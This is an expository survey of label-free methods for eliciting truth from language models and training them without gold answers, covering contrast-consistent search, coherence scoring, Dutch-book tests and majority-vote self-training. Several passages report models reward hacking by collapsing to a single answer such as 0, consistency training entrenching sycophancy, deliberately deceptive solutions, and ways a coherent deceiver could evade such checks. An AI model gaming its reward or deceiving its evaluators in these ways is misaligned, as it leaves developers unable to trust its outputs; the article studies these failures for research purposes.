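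The scoring formula shows why such a remark is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model can predict each label with probability 0.99 if the labels match the professor's opinion, but only 0.80 if they are mathematically correct. Over 1,000 problems, the log probabilities add up to about −10 for the professor's labels and −223 for the correct ones, so the professor's labels score higher. Requiring consistency doesn't help, since a professor who prefers the first solution to the second doesn't also prefer the second to the first. Canavan and colleagues did not run the full method, but this suggests that it would have the same weakness as bootstrapping.

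The researchers did not have to add anything to their political dataset, which contains statements by public figures, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to judge accuracy, all the methods except one kind of ensemble gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments in a set of online comments, most methods detected toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better.

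Unbalanced data caused other problems. A developer who wants to detect sabotage will have plenty of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, and some of the sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured the chance that a method would rate a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

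When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model. It doesn't use the unbalanced data, so the imbalance can't affect it. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that contrast-consistent search reached with that model when the data were balanced. On maths problems, the methods that read internal activity became less accurate when trained only on right solutions, but stayed about as accurate when trained only on wrong ones.

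The third test mixed maths solutions with political statements that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. If the political scores were all in the middle, the figure would be close to 100%, and if they were as spread out as the maths scores, it would be 50%. The figure was below 60% for every method. In a later summary, they add that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, a set of labels that fit together well.

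### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, because if the most prominent feature was the wrong one, another probe might have found the right one. They combined up to 256 probes, weighting them either by how much they agreed with the rest of the group or by how well they did on the easy number comparisons. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity avoided the trap of political leaning in the public figures' statements, but not the similar trap in the online comments.

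They also trained probes to satisfy the contrast-consistent formula on the hard questions while answering the easy ones correctly. Combining the two objectives sometimes worked better than using either alone, but not reliably. The easy questions can rule out a misleading feature only if a probe that followed it would get them wrong. Statements that one number is larger than another, for example, don't mention a professor or politics, so a probe can classify them all correctly without learning to ignore either.

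The same difficulty came up with the honest answerer and the evaluation simulator, which agree on every question that developers can check. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post says that training on easy questions works poorly when the hard ones are different enough. The success with computer commands shows that such training can still work when the difference is quite large, at least with a capable enough model.

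### Whether truth is the most predictable pattern

Defenders of these methods argue that training on text gives truth an advantage over other patterns. Burns explained why in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a post about the 2022 paper. If the first half of a text is accurate, the second half probably is too, so a model that can recognise accurate statements will predict text better. Burns also expected only a few features to behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and use a little extra information to choose the right one. With eight candidates, for example, three well-chosen yes-or-no facts would be enough.

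*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a sceptical reply, argues that the list would probably not be short, because many belief systems look like truth from the inside. Burns conceded that the models of the time might represent only something like what a person would say is true, but thought that a model with superhuman knowledge would also represent what is actually true, because that would help it predict text by well-informed writers. Even then, developers would need at least one question that they know people get wrong to choose between the two.

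*Truth as a compression artifact in language model training* (2026) supports part of the defence. It describes models trained on text in which correct answers competed with errors. When all the errors followed one coherent false rule, the models preferred the correct answers 45% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Adding a second, competing false rule raised this from 47% to 78%, and with ten false rules it reached 88%. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 71% for incoherent errors and 46% for coherent ones.

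In these experiments, correct answers prevailed because the errors were inconsistent with one another. The paper attributes this to training favouring whichever set of answers is easiest to compress into a short description. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result about coherence and short descriptions. It is still unknown whether the same thing happens when large models are trained.

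Coherence can be a good guide to arithmetic, where there are many unrelated ways to be wrong. It is a much worse guide where a single mistaken view is widespread and well worked out, because people's errors on different questions then support one another. A developer can't tell from the score which kind of question they are dealing with. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There would be no correct labels to test the method on, so its failure might go unnoticed until the damage was done.

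## Betting consistency and what it can guarantee

Internal Coherence Maximization relies on a language model to judge which labels go together. Probabilities can meet a stricter standard, because we can check whether they all fit a single probability distribution without knowing the outcomes. The test, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti set out in the 1930s, treats each probability as the price of a bet.

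Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The forecaster should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to get back $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A forecaster who gave 0.4 to each would also lose, by selling both tickets for a total of $0.80 and paying out $1.

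De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if it fits some single distribution over the possible outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate and train AI systems. The resulting test requires only the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions, so it needs no gold labels. It is also complete, meaning that a model that passes it will pass every other test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers.

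### What a coherent forecaster can still get wrong

The table compares four pairs of forecasts. The sure profit is the most that someone betting against the forecaster can guarantee per $1 ticket traded. A lower Brier score is better.

| Rain / no rain | Sure profit | Average Brier score if it rains | Average Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
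| 0.05 / 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The last two forecasters hold opposite views, and nobody can make a Dutch book against either. If it rains, the coherent forecaster who said 0.05 does far worse than the one who contradicted himself. Andrews therefore proposes using the size of a Dutch book as a measurement, or as a penalty added to another training goal, but not as "a standalone objective".

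A 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends, implies that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves its total accuracy, measured by Brier score, whatever happens. The change from the first row of the table to the second is an example, and the gain is small. The guarantee applies only to the total. If it rains, lowering the rain forecast from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that forecast worse, and the total improves only because the other forecast improves by more.

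### Dutch books against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for contradictions in forecasts about share prices. They showed a model an unnamed company's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Those ranges combine into 14 events, such as "any fall" or "a rise of less than one standard deviation". They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

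In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Someone who buys a ticket on each of the two smaller events and sells a ticket on the combined event makes $0.0334 whatever happens, or about $0.011 per ticket.

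With 14 events the best combination of bets is harder to spot, so Andrews and Sarkar find it with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It chooses how many tickets *bᵢ* to buy on each event *i*, or to sell if *bᵢ* is negative, so as to maximise

the minimum over all outcomes of Σ *bᵢ*(*Eᵢ* − *pᵢ*), with Σ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *pᵢ* is the model's probability, and *Eᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sure profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. If it is 0.1, the whole set could be made coherent by moving each probability by at most 0.1.

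The average sure profit over 100 combinations of company and date ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence might therefore help developers compare models on questions without known answers. But making a model more coherent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate, since a stronger model may simply be better at both. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve both scores.

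Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two companies, adding 16 questions about combinations, such as both shares falling sharply, raised the average sure profit by 0.0024, which is more than the entire average sure profit for one company. Extra questions can only give a trader more opportunities, so they also compared sets of equal size, with eight questions each. In the connected sets, four of the questions split one event into all its possible cases, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other sets, the four questions came from different events. Sure profits were higher in the connected sets, by about 0.001 for two companies and 0.002 for two days.

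Irrelevant remarks also raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One remark was that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and another was that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic about the share, or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A model that drifts towards 70% on every question will end up giving 0.7 to both an event and its opposite.

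Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. This helps someone who wants usable forecasts, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reward coherence, because a model that can see all the questions can use arithmetic to make its answers add up without knowing anything more about shares. Asking each question separately makes this harder.

The test also works years before the outcomes are known, when no scoring rule could grade the forecasts. For forecasts of one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average sure profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

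### Training a model against a trader

Andrews and Sarkar suggest that the sure profit could serve as a reward in training. Dragonevskiy, also in September 2026, trained models with a penalty equal to the profit of a bounded trader, which can bet on only a few related claims at a time. Finding every contradiction in a large set of claims can take an impractical amount of computation, but checking pairs is easy. The trader in these experiments bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

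Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary pretraining creates contradictions between formats. Suppose the training text comes equally from two authors. One always asserts a claim and writes formally three-quarters of the time, while the other always denies it and writes formally a quarter of the time. The best predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.75 after a formal prompt and 0.25 after an informal one. A trader can then buy bets on the claim at 0.25 and sell them at 0.75. More text of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts it correctly.

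The first training experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on facts with known answers, using the trader's profit as a penalty. Contradictions between claims and their negations almost vanished, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on short chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a model could keep the trader from profiting by setting every probability to 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

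Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers and gave the trader less weight.

| What the model trained on | Sure profit on negations (median) | Sure profit across formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

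Eight of the ten runs with the trader passed a stability test that Dragonevskiy had fixed in advance. The trader clearly made the model more consistent, but the difference in accuracy between the second and last rows is within the noise. The model learned the facts from the known answers, and the trader kept it from contradicting those facts when they were worded differently. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed, although a few later runs with adjusted settings did not.

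A model can do well on this measure while being overconfident or wrong, which matters for bigger models. Before any of this training, a bettor could make almost no sure profit against the 7-billion-parameter model within a single format, but the model was also close to certain about nearly everything. Dragonevskiy concedes that logical bets can't guarantee a profit against a "coherent flat-earther", whose beliefs are consistent but false. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training language models on self-consistency in general, but they also recommend pairing it with a reward based on known answers, to prevent trivial solutions.

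### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

The best forecasting results combine consistency with outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search for news. For each question, another model wrote related questions, such as one about the opposite event or a series about increasingly broad events. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts together. Its training penalised inaccuracy on the original questions, measured by Brier score, as well as contradictions within each group and large departures from the first forecasts.

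On new questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Moving the original forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the smaller model, the score improved by 2.7%. So most of the gain seems to have come from evidence in the reasoning, and a contradiction between forecasts can help a model use that evidence. A language model without the training also removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

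Training on outcomes alone doesn't ensure coherence either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied betting checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) to a model before and after such training. The possible profit from betting against the model's inconsistent forecasts fell on eight of the nine checks they report. It rose by 46% on the simplest check, which compares the forecasts for an event and its negation.

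Training a model to be consistent can also strengthen its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models bad habits, then applied seven methods that push a model to agree with itself across samples, wordings or formats. Reward hacking usually decreased, but sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem) decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani expect consistency to suppress habits that vary with a prompt's wording and to reinforce stable ones. Their further tests partly complicate this, because training a model on its own outputs without selecting for consistency explained much of the improvement.

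### Coherence as a short description

Dutch books can't distinguish a forecast of 0.05 from one of 0.95, because logic doesn't favour either. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues use a broader notion of coherence that draws on what a pretrained model has learned. They take one answer to each question and define the coherence of the whole set as

χ = Σ log₂ *P*(answer *n* | answers 1 to *n* − 1).

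This is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, so in theory their order makes no difference. With real language models the order matters somewhat, so the theory is an approximation. Internal Coherence Maximization uses a closely related formula, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, including mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, with a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

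An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages. It needs −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits for mayonnaise twice and 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description in a code based on the pretrained model's probabilities. Answers that follow one familiar pattern have shorter descriptions than answers full of unrelated exceptions.

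### The accuracy bound

A preference for short descriptions protects against overfitting, which is when a model fits the known answers but does badly on new questions. Qiu and colleagues consider developers who know *N* answers and choose the set of answers that fits them best, after a penalty for length. If the pretrained model needs *B* bits to describe the entirely correct set, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen set has an accuracy of at least

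1 − √((4*B* + 2 log₂ *e* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*).

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees about 80% accuracy if the truth takes 100 bits to describe, and 37% if it takes 1,000. At 2,500 bits it guarantees nothing. So the guarantee depends on a pretrained model that already encodes the truth in fairly few bits.

It also depends on known answers drawn at random from the full range of questions. Developers can't draw such a sample if nobody can check the answers to some of the questions, and spot checks have the same limit. Qiu and colleagues suggest that maximising coherence alone has much the same effect, because the pretrained model has already learned many answers from its training text. They call this a conjecture and support it with a heuristic argument.

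Their theorem about the best choice of pretrained model shows only that the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the highest worst-case bound. They point out that a method with the best bound can still do worse than others in practice, and they have not run that comparison. A pretrained model is also close to what people write, so a widespread mistake may have a shorter description under it than the truth does.

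Qiu and colleagues answer the worry about conspiracy theories by arguing that most false belief systems clash with the pretraining data and so score badly. But they add that the truth must fit the pretrained model better than the model's typical set of answers does, or the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

### A debate without a judge

Qiu and colleagues also claim that debate is an exact instance of coherence optimisation. In their version, a model alternates between two questions about a claim, why it is correct and why it is incorrect. It starts with the argument in favour, and each later argument takes the latest opposing one into account. The model therefore samples one argument given the other at each step, a procedure statisticians call Gibbs sampling. Over many rounds, this produces pairs of arguments in proportion to their joint probability, or concentrates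 on the most probable pairs if the designers lower the sampling temperature.

Nobody judges this debate, and neither side wins or earns a reward. The proof therefore doesn't cover debates rewarded by an outside judge's verdict, such as those Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 or those in the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics. The procedure ends with a well-prepared argument on each side, but it doesn't decide whether the claim is true.

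The two sides also have to take turns. If both rewrote at once, as Carro and colleagues' debaters did, each would be answering a message the other had already replaced. In the sauce example, suppose the first answers are mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup on the fries. The burger answer changes to mustard to suit the ketchup, while the fries answer changes to suit the mayonnaise, so the new pair clashes as badly as the old one.

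### Coherence compared with a model judge

To see whether coherence can reveal deception, Qiu and colleagues collected GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. Some of the solutions were honest attempts, and for others they had told GPT-5 to be "incorrect but convincing". A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored both. Its score as a judge was the total log probability that it gave to the solutions one at a time. The coherence score measured how much more probable the solutions became when the model read them together:

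log *P*(all the solutions together) − Σ log *P*(each solution alone).

The judge's score favoured the deceptive solutions, and the coherence score favoured the honest ones. This is encouraging, since such a small model could hardly have followed the mathematics. But the judge's score measured only how predictable the text was and involved no verdict on whether a solution was correct, so the result tells us little about judges that work through a problem. Qiu and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training. A deceiver that applied the same wrong method to all five problems might get a high coherence score.

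They also used coherence to improve answers. A model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly rewrote its solutions to school maths problems after reading some of its other solutions. Early versions sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers, so they continued to generate about half the new answers using the original context. After 40 rounds, accuracy on 200 new problems had risen from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. The model's published score on the same benchmark, with different prompting, is 44.4%, so the procedure may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

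In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, then rewrote its answers over 2,048 rounds. The science answers took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers reported the clearest of three set-ups, but all three showed the same trend. The answers had become easier to predict from one another but much less useful for learning about photosynthesis.

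### Reflective equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues compare the end point of coherence optimisation with the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising their general principles or their judgements about particular cases until they all fit together. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs may support each other, which some consider circular. Qiu and colleagues connect this dispute to the difference between their own measure, where each answer rests on earlier ones, and Internal Coherence Maximization, where every answer rests on all the others.

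Qiu and colleagues argue that false ideologies can almost always be detected because they conflict with new observations, and cite the conflict between the defence of slavery and universal human rights. Yet a defender of slavery could also have restored coherence by rejecting universal rights. They leave open whether a pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out one equilibrium.

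## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority

The coherence rewards described so far compare a model's answers to different questions, but a simpler reward compares its repeated answers to the same question. For example, the model attempts a maths problem 64 times. A program finds the most common final answer, then gives 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest, so nobody has to supply a verdict or a gold label.

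Two groups published this method in spring 2025. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions, but not the answers, from the benchmarks used to test them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, mostly used larger, separate training sets. The vote takes almost no extra compute, because the usual training method already samples several answers to each question.

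This reward has features of both internal coherence and peer agreement. As in peer agreement, each attempt is rewarded for matching other attempts. But the attempts all come from one model, so the vote also measures how consistent that model is. Its 64 samples differ only through the randomness of sampling, whereas different models might have different blind spots.

### A gain that voting should not allow

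*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a theorem that a majority vote on a single question can't carry more information about which answer is right than the samples already contain. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out that if training repeats the vote and the majority answer stays the same, the probability of that answer climbs towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

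Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%. If each update doubles the odds of the most common answer, three updates raise the wrong answer's share to 84% and cut the right answer's share to 8%.

Yet training on the vote often works nearly as well as training on gold labels. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%, and its single-attempt accuracy from 46.7% to 83.4%. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answers every time, its single-attempt accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%. In four of Shafayat and colleagues' runs, training on the vote produced between 55% and 100% of the improvement that training on gold labels did.

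Part of the gain has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model used by Zuo and colleagues solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them, and its replies averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones probably has enough mathematical ability already and has to learn to finish and state its answer.

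Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On the hard AIME 2024 competition problems, the majority was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the majority answer, even when it was also wrong, so they correctly received 0. But when no attempt is right, the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer and makes it more probable, whereas gold labels would give every attempt 0 and leave the model unchanged.

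### Errors that cancel in the sum

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the puzzle comes from looking at one question at a time. For each question, training computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded answers more probable. It then adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and applies the sum. Because all the questions share the same parameters, the sum changes the model's answers to every one of them. With batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

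A wrong majority therefore has little effect on its own question and matters mainly through what it adds to the batch's summed gradient. Gold gradients from different questions partly share a direction. If the errors in the vote share none, the gold signal outgrows them as the batch gets larger, just as 100 one-metre steps in one direction cover 100 metres, while 100 steps in random directions end about 10 metres from the start.

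Wilson and colleagues write the update from voting as

*G*(vote) = (1 − β) *G*(gold) + *E*,

where *E* is at right angles to the gold update. The factor 1 − β changes only the length of the step, much like a different learning rate, while *E* changes its direction. If *R* is the length of *E* divided by the length of the gold update, then

*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ² / *s*₉²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ₉).

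Here *B* is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority. The typical lengths of the error and the gold gradient for one question are *s*ₑ and *s*₉. ρₑ measures how closely the errors on different questions align, from 0 if they have no direction in common to 1 if they all point the same way, and ρ₉ does the same for the gold gradients. As the batch grows, *R* shrinks towards zero if ρₑ is 0, however often the majority is wrong, but levels off at ε(*s*ₑ/*s*₉)√(ρₑ/ρ₉) if ρₑ is positive.

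In this invented example, 30% of majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and ρ₉ is 0.02.

| Questions per update | *R* with scattered errors (ρₑ = 0) | *R* with shared errors (ρₑ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

### Measurements on five models

To test this, Wilson and colleagues sampled answers from five models and calculated the update that each reward would have produced from the same answers. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, so they used the agreement between gold updates as their benchmark. The last column corrects for the noise from the choice of questions, and its values can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling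 error.

| Model | Gold compared with gold | Vote compared with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The errors were as scattered as the theory requires. For Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients from different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right. The errors in the vote had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards would produce.

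These comparisons leave out questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because gold labels produce no update on them, though the majority vote still can. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but *R* rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The update from a real batch of that size therefore differs more from the gold-label update than the table suggests.

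They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer, then tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which resembled its training questions. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, nearly three times as many as resampling alone would explain. It went from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68. The model must have carried over something it learned from other problems.

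Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. He and colleagues used a reward for confidence to train a model on one problem at a time, picking problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two other problems, even though a single training problem leaves no other errors to cancel against. They think training makes the model more decisive everywhere, which helps wherever its favoured answer is right. Their test was generous, though, because they had already seen the model learn to answer both problems correctly when it trained on them directly.

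### Random mistakes, rules and learned judges

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold labels in two ways. They either flipped rewards at random or flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They compared these rewards, along with several others, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
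|---|---|---|
| Gold, flipped at random | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold, flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Matching one attempt picked at random | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

Random flips weaken the signal without changing its direction. If 30% of rewards are flipped, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.4 but still favours right answers on every question. The length rule pushes the model towards shorter answers on every question, and at 31% the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

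A judge's error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it should be used to train a model. Random errors on 30% of answers would slow training down, but systematic errors on 10% would teach the model to give the answers the judge wrongly rewards. The weaknesses that Kenton and colleagues suspected in their frozen judge would be systematic errors.

The learned reward model in the table, which scores answers as a judge would, did fairly well: its cosine of 0.982 means its update was about 11 degrees off the gold direction. But a larger batch would not remove that deviation, and Wilson and colleagues measured it before the model had trained against this judge. In Google DeepMind's baseline, the judge became less reliable as the generator learned which answers the judge scored highly. Wilson and colleagues also tested only one reward model. Its errors were at least as closely aligned as those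 from the length rule, yet its update stayed much closer to gold, so the size and direction of a shared error also matter.

### Runs that ended in a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues' training went well on two sets of problems, but not on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000. With DAPO, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did with gold labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the number 1.

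A model can maximise this reward by giving the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with itself and earns 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering 0 to every maths problem would fool a majority vote.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, rewarded on science questions for matching its own majority answer, improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a sugar solution of a certain strength would take 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every attempt gave the same answer, so all of them earned full reward, although anyone reading the answers would have spotted the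 problem.

Careful tuning doesn't seem to prevent this either. He et al. varied four settings across five rewards based on a model's own outputs, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

### From one update to a whole run

The cancellation result is consistent with these failures because it describes a single update. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, and the collapses came hundreds of steps later. An update can point in the right direction given the model's present errors while also changing its future errors.

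The vote and gold labels already gave different results by step 20 of their own runs. Majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote and to 84.5% with gold labels. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the vote and 26.2 with gold labels, so the vote mostly taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it would have reached by majority. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors from different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, which is small but well above the 0.001 for random rewards. The errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would.

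Habitually answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, because every question then trains the model toward the same answer. A likely starting point is the hardest questions, though nobody has traced the process in detail. On AIME 2024, the most common answer initially made up only 16.6% of the model's attempts. If a model began ending a fifth of its attempts with 0, that answer could win the vote on many such questions at once, and each win would strengthen the habit. Once every attempt agrees, every reward equals the group average, so the advantages are all zero and the reward can no longer correct the habit.

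This would explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw earlier collapse on harder problems. When they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. They could identify these problems without gold labels by choosing those with the largest majorities. Very small training sets also helped. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse in 600 steps, but training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. They think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

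Another remedy is to hold the vote once, before training, and keep those labels fixed. A model that answers 0 to everything then loses reward, because the labels no longer change with its answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that this stabilised training and gave similar accuracy, but Wilson and colleagues found a drawback. At step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking popular answers with an outside tool, so that the reward depends partly on external resolution.

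The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths using the vote, and it got worse even as its reward rose. Yet Wilson and colleagues had found that this model's first update pointed in the gold direction. One possible reason is that its gold gradients are less closely aligned than those of the Qwen models, so a weaker shared error can outweigh them. After Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version on written-out reasoning, training on the vote improved it.

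A developer without gold labels can't measure how scattered the errors are, because an error is the difference between the vote's update and the update the gold label would give. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published a month after Wilson and colleagues' paper, still describes the field as having no formal account of when such labels are reliable. Total collapse is easy to see without labels because the model gives the same answer to every question. A widespread misconception would be much harder to notice, because the model could make the same mistake on every question and still give each one a different, plausible answer. Wilson and colleagues expect the vote to fail in subjects with widespread misconceptions, but all their measurements come from mathematics.

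## Peer prediction among language models

A majority vote among one model's samples can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Other models might correct it, but rewarding participants for agreement can encourage dishonest reports, a problem that predates language models. Suppose a buyer has a bad experience with an online seller who has excellent reviews. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so if the site pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, the buyer can expect to earn more by writing a good review than an honest one.

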